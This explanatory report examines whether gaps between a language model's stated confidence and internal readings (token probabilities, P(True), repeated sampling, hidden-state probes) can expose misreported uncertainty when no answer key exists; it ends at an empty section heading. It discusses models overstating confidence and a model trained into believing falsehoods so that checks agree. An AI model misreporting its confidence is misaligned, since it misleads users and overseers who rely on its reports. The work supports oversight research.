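# Stated and internal confidence in language models: can disagreement between them expose misreported uncertainty without an answer key?

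## Confidence, accuracy and honesty when there is no answer key

When a user asks a language model how sure it is of an answer, its reply is its stated confidence, which may be a percentage, a category such as "very likely", or a hedge. Researchers can also estimate the model's confidence without asking for it, using the probabilities it computes as it writes, the numbers inside its network, or how often it repeats an answer when asked the same question again. These estimates are internal readings, and they often disagree with the stated confidence on the same question. The disagreement is most interesting when there is no answer key, meaning a list of known correct answers to check against.

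Mathematics now produces many such questions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five physicists examined the first submission. On 25 November the committee released the rest of the material, with each item marked as unassessed (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*). Suppose a physicist asks a model whether the theorem in one of those items is the theorem that OpenAI announced, and the model answers "Yes" with 95% confidence. In practice this is the hard question, because a computer can verify a formal proof, but people have to judge whether it proves the right theorem. The formal theorem in the first submission was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory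 was Yang–Mills theory, and the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

Experts will not settle the physicist's question quickly. The committee accepted the first formal proof on 10 November, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee does "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, rejects the claim that the result solves half of the official prize problem. OpenAI's earlier release of 722 mathematical manuscripts raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. The company withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician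 Melissa Lee points out that some long technical papers take years to review. The physicist may therefore have to rely mostly on the 95% for a long time.

### Where the probabilities come from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list using that list and those of the tokens before it. The list for a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state.

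After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state of the final token by a matrix with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. The product is one score per entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of entry $i$. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The program then picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

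A probability of 0.844 on the token "Yes" is the probability that the text continues with "Yes". Whether it is also the chance that "Yes" is the right answer has to be tested. The physicist's "95%" is produced the same way, since its digits are tokens too. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) concludes from this that a stated confidence is just more text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. That is correct about the origin of the number but doesn't settle what the number depends on. The hidden states that produce the digits could carry information about whether the answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they do, but that a readout failure keeps this information from reaching the stated number.

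Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then use instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer by training it on requests paired with good responses. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. The public mostly talks to the resulting instruct models, and the extra training changes their hidden states and token probabilities as well as how they respond.

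### Calibration and discrimination

Confidences are calibrated if the answers given at 70% turn out right about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (ten bins is common) and compare the share of right answers in each bin with the bin's average confidence:

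$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. An ECE of 0 is perfect. An ECE of 0.25 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 25 percentage points on average.

Discrimination is how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

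The two can come apart completely. Take ten questions on which a model gets six right and four wrong, and two ways in which it might assign confidence:

| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scheme B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.374 | 1 |

Scheme A comes from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). It is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers given a confidence of 0.60 are right. But it can't help a reader decide which answers to believe, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence, making all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer ties. Scheme B is badly overconfident, but a reader who learned that 0.95 marks a wrong answer could sort every answer correctly.

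Most real confidence scores lie between these, and using a score with middling discrimination to filter out errors also removes many correct answers. Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC on realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, then withheld its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5%. This removed 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%.

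In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's stated probabilities on forecasting questions ranked answers about as well as a probe did, but were less well calibrated. The probe was a small model fitted to the forecasting model's hidden states to predict correctness. AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.758 for the stated probabilities and 0.756 for the probe. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe, and forecasts stated at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. Fitting the probe requires known outcomes, so its better calibration is weak evidence about how confident the model itself was.

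For the physicist's 95%, discrimination is probably the bigger worry. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruct models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Those are small models, and the strongest current ones may do better, but a single 95% is hard to interpret without knowing what the same model gives for its other answers.

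Internal readings are not automatically better. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, compared base and instruct versions of three model families on multiple-choice tests and took confidence from the answer tokens' probabilities. On a general-knowledge test, the base version of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 65%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The instruct version scored 71%, but its ECE was 0.25. The instruct version had the higher ECE in all three families.

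### Accurate, calibrated, faithful, honest

People who call a confidence "right" may mean any of four things.

| A stated confidence is… | if it matches… | Judged on | Needs an answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | whether this answer is right (near 100% if right, near 0% if wrong) | one answer | yes |
| calibrated | how often answers at that confidence are right | many answers | yes |
| faithful | a chosen internal reading | one answer | no |
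| honest | the confidence the model has, if it has one | one answer | no, but it needs an account of what the model's confidence is |

Faithfulness is the newest of these research targets. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that calibration research has mostly studied whether confidence tracks correctness rather than whether it reflects the model's internal beliefs. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) makes the same distinction. For a response that makes several claims, Yona and colleagues score faithfulness as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the confidence each claim's wording conveys and the model's measured internal confidence in that claim. Computing this score doesn't require knowing whether the claims are true.

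The definition of honesty used here comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which calls a system truthful if everything it states is true and honest if it believes everything it states. A stated confidence of 95% is then honest if the model is 95% confident. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on what a model believes. Evans and colleagues suggest that a good way of ascribing beliefs to a system would predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour, but they leave open whether the systems of their day had beliefs at all. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) instead uses "honesty" for confidence that matches the model's actual ability, which is calibration.

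Each property can hold while the other three fail. The cases below are made up and assume, for the sake of argument, that the model has a confidence of its own.

- **Accurate only.** A model says 95% about everything and is right 60% of the time. On one question its answer happens to be right, so the 95% is close to the mark, although its own confidence there was 55% and its internal reading was 55% too.
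- **Calibrated only.** A model says 60% about everything and is right 60% of the time. Its own confidence, and the internal reading, are 95% on half of the answers and 25% on the other half. The 60% never matches either, and it is a poor guide to any single answer.
- **Faithful only.** Training has drilled a stock answer into a model, which gives it 19 times out of 20 and states 95%. That matches the internal reading if the chosen reading is how often it repeats itself. But the answer is wrong, most of its 95% answers are wrong, and whenever it has to act on this one it behaves as though the claim were doubtful.
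- **Honest only.** A model is 95% confident of a wrong date, says so, and is overconfident in general. The chosen reading is the probability of the exact words of its answer, and that comes to 40% because the model could have written the same date in several ways.

Evans and colleagues would call the honest model here deluded. They warn that if training rewards both honesty and some false statement, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Its stated confidence and internal readings would then agree, so comparing them would not reveal the false belief.

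### What can be measured without the answers

Computing ECE requires $\text{acc}_m$, the share of answers that were right, which can't be determined from the confidences alone. If a model gives a thousand answers at 95% confidence, the confidences are the same whether 950 or 200 of the answers are right. The confidence gap, the difference between stated confidence and an internal reading on the same answer, uses only numbers that come from the model, so anyone with enough access to the model could compute it today for the unassessed theorem.

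Comparing two sets of predictions can sometimes reveal miscalibration without an answer key. Kong and colleagues call two predictors mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated, which can be checked from the predictions alone. In their example, one predictor gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, while a second always gives 50%. A calibrated predictor's average prediction must equal the true rate. These predictors average 40% and 50%, so at least one is miscalibrated whatever happens to the investments, and a bettor could place wagers with both that make money on average regardless of the outcomes. Similarly, if a model's stated confidence averages 95% over a set of answers and an internal reading of its confidence in those answers averages 70%, they cannot both be calibrated.

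But if the 70% were 90%, the contradiction would disappear. Both predictors would average 50%, and both could be calibrated despite differing by 40 points on every case, because one has more information than the other. So even a large gap on one question doesn't show that either number is miscalibrated. Agreement doesn't show that the numbers are calibrated either, since two readings that are both 95% on every question are mutually calibrated and may both be far too high.

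A contradiction between two predictors also does not show which one is miscalibrated. To get past this, Kong and colleagues assume that the base model is calibrated and adjust the instruct model until the two are compatible. Without using labels to fit the correction, they cut the ECE of the instruct version of Qwen3-8B from 0.127 to 0.035 on the general-knowledge test. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the base model was a poorer reference, the ECE fell only from 0.253 to 0.134. They recommend the method only where prior knowledge or a small labelled sample supports the choice of predictor to trust.

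This report examines the idea that when a model's stated confidence differs from a measure of its internal confidence in the same answer, the difference is evidence that the model is misreporting its uncertainty. If so, an overseer could look for misreported uncertainty on questions whose answers nobody can check, because measuring the difference doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

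## Three ways to read a model's confidence

An overseer computes a confidence gap by subtracting an internal reading from the stated confidence. Each internal reading measures something slightly different, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which one the overseer chooses.

This section uses one example throughout, and both the example and its numbers are invented. Someone asks a model which planet in the Solar System has the hottest surface, and the model answers Mercury. The right answer is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat, but Mercury is a tempting guess because it is nearest the Sun.

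### Token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The prompt lists the options (A for Mercury, B for Venus, C for Mars, D for Jupiter) and ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options:

$$C_{\text{option}} = \frac{P_{\text{chosen}}}{\sum_{O} P_O}, \qquad P_O = \max_{t \in T_O} p(t)$$

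Here $T_O$ is the set of tokens that stand for option $O$. If there are several, such as "A" and "a", the formula uses the most probable one.

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54, "a" 0.06, "B" 0.18, "C" 0.03 and "D" 0.02, with the other 0.17 going to tokens that aren't options. Its token-probability confidence in Mercury is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.70. This measures how strongly the model favors Mercury over the other planets on the list. If the list had left out Venus and the other probabilities had stayed the same, the confidence would have been 0.92, although Mercury would be no more likely to be right.

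Most questions come without options, and then researchers usually average over the tokens of the answer. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses the mean log-probability:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens of the answer. Taking $e^{\bar{\ell}}$ turns the result back into a typical probability per token.

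Averaging can let the wording of an answer outweigh its content. Suppose the model answers, "The planet with the hottest surface in the Solar System is Mercury", and each of the twelve words is one token. The first eleven mostly repeat the question, so they are easy to predict, and the model gives each a probability of 0.98. Only "Mercury" answers the question, and it gets 0.70. The whole sentence scores 0.95. If "Mercury" had got only 0.40, the sentence would still have scored 0.91, whereas a one-word answer would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.40.

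*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) points out that grammar and word choice influence token probabilities. The 0.95 above mostly measures how predictable an English sentence is. Wording can also lower the score, as in the earlier example of a date that the model could have written in several ways. The reading still has some value, since *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that solutions a model writes with low token probabilities are wrong more often.

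### P(True)

One way around the wording problem is to have the model judge its answer as a whole. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sample an answer from the model and show it back in a new prompt as a "Proposed Answer". The prompt asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the two options. The probability of "True" is P(True). *Inside-Out* (2025) applies softmax to the scores of the two letters alone:

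$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

If the model is shown "Mercury" and gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.15, then P(True) is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The phrasing of the original answer matters much less here, because the judgement is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged an answer more accurately when the prompt also showed them several of their other samples. They suspect that models' own samples are harder for them to judge than answers written by people, because those samples may lie close to the models' borderline between valid and invalid answers.

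P(True) counts as an internal reading because it is a token probability, but the token answers a question about correctness, so P(True) depends on the prompt in much the same way as stated confidence does. If training has made a model inclined to endorse its own answers, that could raise both P(True) and the stated percentage. Close agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence that the stated confidence is faithful than agreement with a reading taken without asking the model whether it is right.

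### Repeated answers

Someone who can see only the model's text can still estimate its confidence by asking the same question many times. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sample several answers, group the ones that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0 if every answer falls in one group, and it grows as the answers spread out across the groups.

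$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c), \qquad p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s)$$

Here $c$ is a group, or cluster, and $p(s)$ is the probability of sampled answer $s$. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each cluster as $p(c)$. To form the clusters, a second model checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go in the same cluster only if each entails the other.

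Suppose ten attempts at the planet question give "Mercury" three times, "It's Mercury" twice, "The planet Mercury" twice, "Venus" twice and "It is Venus" once. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 1.56. Grouping the answers by meaning gives two clusters, Mercury with a share of 0.7 and Venus with 0.3, and the semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. Ten answers that all differed in meaning would have a semantic entropy of 2.30.

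The entailment test can put answers that agree into different clusters. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples, such as two descriptions of mammals where only one adds "like humans and dogs". If two of the seven Mercury answers had mentioned that Mercury is nearest the Sun, the test could have put those two in their own cluster. That would raise the semantic entropy from 0.61 to 1.03, even though the model named each planet just as often.

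Entropy isn't on a scale from 0 to 1, so subtracting it from a percentage makes no sense. For a confidence gap, the measure in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* is more convenient. It draws $K$ further answers $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and has a judge model mark the ones that contradict a given sentence $s$:

$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[R_k \text{ contradicts } s]$$

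Three of the ten samples contradict "Mercury", so this sampling consistency is 0.70.

Both measures describe the spread of one model's answers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides uncertainty about meaning into an aleatoric part, the randomness in a given model's output, and an epistemic part, which comes from not knowing what the model's parameters ought to be. Semantic entropy equals the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will repeat it in nearly every sample, so its semantic entropy will be close to 0.

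### Stated confidence

Asking the model how sure it is requires no formula, but the researcher has to choose the question and the scale. Yang and colleagues tried 17 prompts on 11 models. Some prompts asked for a percentage or a decimal between 0 and 1. Others asked for a letter or a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Kumar and colleagues use six phrases instead: "very certain" (1.0), "fairly certain" (0.8), "moderately certain" (0.6), "somewhat certain" (0.4), "not certain" (0.2) and "very uncertain" (0). Their prompt also presents the answer as another language model's, to reduce any bias the model has towards its own answers.

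If the model picks the top category for Mercury, its stated confidence is 1.0 on one of these scales and 0.9 on the other, so the choice of scale alone changes the confidence gap by ten percentage points. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only how stated and internal confidence rank the answers. However, a rank correlation can't measure the gap on a single answer.

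The wording of the prompt also affects how well calibrated the stated confidence is. For the larger models, Yang and colleagues got the best results from a prompt that asked for the probability of being correct, explained at some length what the score should reflect, and gave five example scores. It brought the average distance between confidence and accuracy down to about 7 percentage points. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, elaborate prompts made calibration worse, and the simple request for a probability helped most. These models date from 2024, and the best prompt for a current one may well be different. But a current model's stated confidence in an answer probably still depends on the prompt, so a gap between stated and internal confidence that appears under one prompt may vanish under another.

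Users seldom ask for a percentage, so the only sign of doubt may be a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". The usual approach is to score a hedge by how decisive it would sound to a person. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* instead tries to measure what a hedge means when a particular model uses it. A judge model picks out the hedge in each sentence. On 300 sentences that the researchers also labelled by hand, 97% of the hedges it reported were real and it missed none. The value of a hedge is the average sampling consistency of the sentences that contain it. If sentences with "I think" average 0.80, the hedge has a value of 0.80 for that model on that set of questions.

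These values don't transfer very well. Across the 13 models tested, they missed the measured confidence of new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on average within one question set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different set. Because a hedge's value comes from an internal reading, the average gap between stated and internal confidence is zero by construction on the questions that supplied the value, so a gap can appear there only in individual sentences.

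In the running example, the model simply says that it is 95% sure of Mercury.

### Probes on hidden states

To train a probe, researchers first choose which hidden states to use. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, take them from a middle layer at the last token of the question (before the model has written anything), at the last token of the answer, and as an average over all the answer's tokens. They train a small neural network on these states to predict whether the model's answer is right.

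On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama3-8B answered 62.5% of the questions correctly. The probe that read only the question predicted whether the model would be right with 72.0% accuracy, against 72.9% for the last answer token and 74.0% for the average. Much of the information the probe uses is therefore present before the model answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the corresponding figures were 73.8%, 74.7% and 75.4%. These are close to the 72.5% that a probe would score by always predicting failure, because the model answered only 27.5% of those questions correctly.

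Many probes are simpler than a neural network. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) got its strongest results from logistic regression:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the output is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. When the target $y$ is a number rather than a yes or no, researchers often use ridge regression, which chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

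$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^{\top} h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The choice of $\lambda$ can change what the probe finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which studies probes in general and not confidence, compared the directions that probes found with a direction selected because intervening on it changes the model's behaviour. When the target was birth years in Llama-2-7B, a probe with no penalty was 84.7° away from that direction, and one with a well-chosen $\lambda$ was 26.3° away. So a probe can predict a quantity well from a part of the hidden state that the model hardly uses.

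The training target matters even more. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fitted two kinds of probe to the same hidden states from 3,000 trivia questions, using logistic regression to predict whether the answer was right and ridge regression to predict the stated confidence. Suppose the hidden state after "Mercury" consists of just two numbers, $h_1 = 0.8$ and $h_2 = -1.2$ (in Qwen2-7B it has 3,584). Three invented probes could then give three quite different outputs:

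| What the probe learned to predict | Fitted formula | Output for "Mercury" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | $\sigma(0.5h_1 + 1.5h_2 + 0.6)$ | 0.31 |
| The share of repeated answers that agree | $0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2 + 0.5$ | 0.70 |
| The stated confidence | $0.2h_1 - 0.1h_2 + 0.65$ | 0.93 |

Papers may call any of these three numbers the model's internal confidence, but only the 0.31 estimates whether Mercury is right. The 0.93 estimates the 95% that the model stated, and the difference between them is the probe's fitting error. The 0.70 is a quick substitute for sampling ten answers, so it will miss whatever sampling misses. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports a similar separation in real models, where the directions for accuracy and for stated confidence were nearly at right angles.

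Even a probe trained on correctness may rely on a shortcut. According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all help to predict whether an answer is right, so a probe can score well without any other information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this for difficulty. In comparisons across questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe that mainly detects hard questions is useful to an overseer, but a gap between its estimate and the model's stated confidence would show that the model is overconfident on hard questions, without showing that it doubts this particular answer.

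Probes are not always the better measure either. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes did at least as well as output-based scores before any adjustment. After the researchers rescaled every score against known outcomes, output-based scores became much more competitive on calibration error, while a linear probe kept a slight lead on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

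### Where a probe beats the output

The best evidence that probes can pick up something the output misses comes from *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, with right and wrong answers supplied for each. They fed these answers to the models instead of letting the models write their own (teacher forcing). They then trained a logistic probe on the hidden state at the last token to tell right answers from wrong ones, and tested it on held-out questions. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

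| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The difference almost disappears on ordinary questions. For those, Cho and colleagues compared P(True) with an even simpler probe, which first reduces the hidden state to a few dimensions and then checks whether the result $x$ lies closer to the average for right answers, $\mu_c$, or to the average for wrong ones, $\mu_i$:

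$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert} + e^{-\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert}}$$

With Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on sets of science, fact-checking and common-sense questions, and this probe reached 0.91 to 0.97. In the same comparison on TruthfulQA, P(True) reached 0.48 and the probe reached 0.93. The table lists 0.64 instead of 0.48, so the exact figure for P(True) is uncertain, but both are far below the probe's.

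Misconceptions would produce this pattern. Where a model has absorbed a misconception from its training text, the misconception is the most likely continuation of the question, so its tokens get high probabilities. Repeated samples agree on it, and the model is likely to reply "True" when a prompt shows the answer back. Cho and colleagues measured an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both close to 0 on a scale that reaches 1.61 for the five samples they drew. All of these readings measure what the model is disposed to say. Its hidden states hold more than that, plausibly including traces of texts that correct the error, and a probe trained on known answers can learn to give weight to those traces. The invented probe could therefore give Mercury 0.31 when seven samples in ten are Mercury.

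There is also some evidence that the model uses the direction the probe finds. Pushing Qwen2-7B's hidden states one way along this direction while the model answered questions raised its error rate to 61%, and pushing them the other way lowered the rate to 52%. Pushing them along a random direction changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

We can't conclude that the model believes the answer is Venus, because people supplied the labels and the probe may have learned to recognize statements of popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues checked for superficial cues. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and a probe still reached 0.93 on unseen questions after the researchers added openings such as "Simply put" to the answers. But adding an opening doesn't change the rest of the answer, so this check would not catch a pattern in how TruthfulQA's true answers are written.

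*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer, in reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters that wrote their own answers to factual questions. The probes were far better calibrated than the stated scores, but they didn't detect answers that the model gave consistently and wrongly, which are the cases where the TruthfulQA probe did so well. The most likely explanation is that the TruthfulQA probe was trained on many labelled misconceptions and could use the finished answer. If so, a probe won't catch misconceptions in a new field unless its training included similar ones. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the TruthfulQA result holds for answers that models write freely.

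### Moving a probe to questions without an answer key

An overseer who has no answer key for a set of questions can train a correctness probe on other questions whose answers are known, then apply it to that set. This avoids the need for labels on the new questions only if the probe transfers to them.

In Cho and colleagues' tests, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary question sets, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a set of made-up and genuine answers in a different format, it scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, which shows that the hidden states did contain information about which answers were right, but its direction was almost at right angles to the first probe's. An overseer using the first probe would have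 trusted the wrong answers more, and would have needed an answer key for HaluEval to discover the problem.

Training a probe on several question sets at once helps a lot. When tested on a set left out of training, such probes had average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruct models, but only between 0.50 and 0.56 for the three GPT-2 models. A probe can work with few labels if its training questions are similar to the ones it is tested on. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, 25 labelled answers were enough for an AUROC of 0.78, and 400 for 0.91. A physicist worried about a formal theorem might be able to collect a few dozen cases in which experts settled whether a theorem proved what its author claimed, which would be a far better training set than trivia.

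Calculating a confidence gap also requires stated and internal confidence to be on the same scale. When the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* was applied to a set of 500 mathematics problems, its ranking of answers carried over but its probabilities didn't. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the probability that they know the answer to a question, and found that the predictions partly generalised to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. A transferred probe may therefore be good enough to pick out the most doubtful answers even if its scores mean little as probabilities.

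An earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and trains a probe so that the two probabilities of being true add up to one. Truth has this property, but so does anything else that flips between a statement and its negation. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) criticise CCS for drifting towards signals unrelated to truth, and measured its average accuracy at 57% to 63% on three collections of true and false statements. Their own probe, also trained without an answer key, reached 68% to 90%. It learns from how uncertain the model is when checking each statement, which they measure partly by asking the model for its confidence. The probe may be good at detecting falsehoods, but because it learned from stated confidences,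 it can't be used to test them.

### What each reading requires

For the invented answer, the stated 95% matches the mean token probability of the full sentence. It is 15 points above P(True), 25 points above the option probability and the sampling consistency, and 64 points above the correctness probe. The table lists what an overseer needs for each reading. "None" in the last column means only that the reading can be computed without labels, since testing its calibration always requires them.

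| Reading | Value for "Mercury" (invented) | Access and extra work | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number or category | 95% | Text only; a few more tokens | None |
| Hedging words | – | Text only; a judge model, and repeated sampling if the hedge's value comes from the model's own usage | None |
| Option probability | 0.70 | Token probabilities | None |
| Mean token probability | 0.95 | Token probabilities | None |
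| P(True) | 0.80 | Token probabilities; one more prompt | None |
| Sampling consistency | 0.70 (semantic entropy 0.61) | Text only; several more answers and a model to compare them | None |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.31 | Hidden states | Right and wrong answers to other questions, similar enough for the probe to transfer |
| Probe trained on self-consistency | 0.70 | Hidden states; repeated sampling during training | None from people; the model's own samples supply the target |
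| Probe trained on stated confidence | 0.93 | Hidden states | None from people; the model's own scores supply the target |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | – | Hidden states; pairs of statements and negations | None |

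## How far the readings disagree on the same questions

For the invented answer "Mercury", the stated 95% matched one internal reading and was 64 points above another. Studies of real models compare the readings over hundreds or thousands of answers, so researchers have to reduce the gaps to a few summary numbers. Two sensible summaries of the same data can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Measuring disagreement

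Write $s_i$ for the stated confidence in answer $i$ and $c_i$ for an internal reading of the same answer, both between 0 and 1. Three summaries over $n$ answers are common:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(c_i-\bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar{c})^2}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i-c_i|, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-c_i)$$

The correlation $r$ measures whether the two readings rise and fall together. It is 1 if they have a perfect increasing linear relationship, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they have a perfect decreasing one. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to the answers' ranks on each reading. The distance $D$ is how far apart the readings are on average. The signed gap $G$ gives the direction of the difference, and is positive when the model states more confidence than the internal reading supports.

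Two invented models, with four answers each, show how badly these can conflict:

| | Token-probability confidence | Stated confidence | $r$ | $D$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | 1 | 0.23 | +0.23 |
| Model B | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 | −1 | 0.04 | 0 |

Model A's stated confidence is higher than its token probability on every answer, but both rank the four answers in the same order, and anyone who knew the pattern could recover the token probabilities exactly. Model B's stated confidence is always within 6 points of its token probability, but it is highest for the answers with the lowest token probability. Model A would therefore be more useful for choosing which answers to double-check, and Model B for taking each percentage at face value. An overseer looking for misreported uncertainty would flag Model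 A if she measured the distance between stated confidence and token probability, and Model B if she measured their correlation.

Each measure also has its own weakness. The signed gap is 0 for a model that overstates its confidence by 30 points on half of its answers and understates it by 30 on the rest. Correlation is unreliable when nearly all of a model's stated confidences are the same. If 98 answers in 100 get 95%, $r$ depends almost entirely on the other two.

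### The faithfulness score and its baseline

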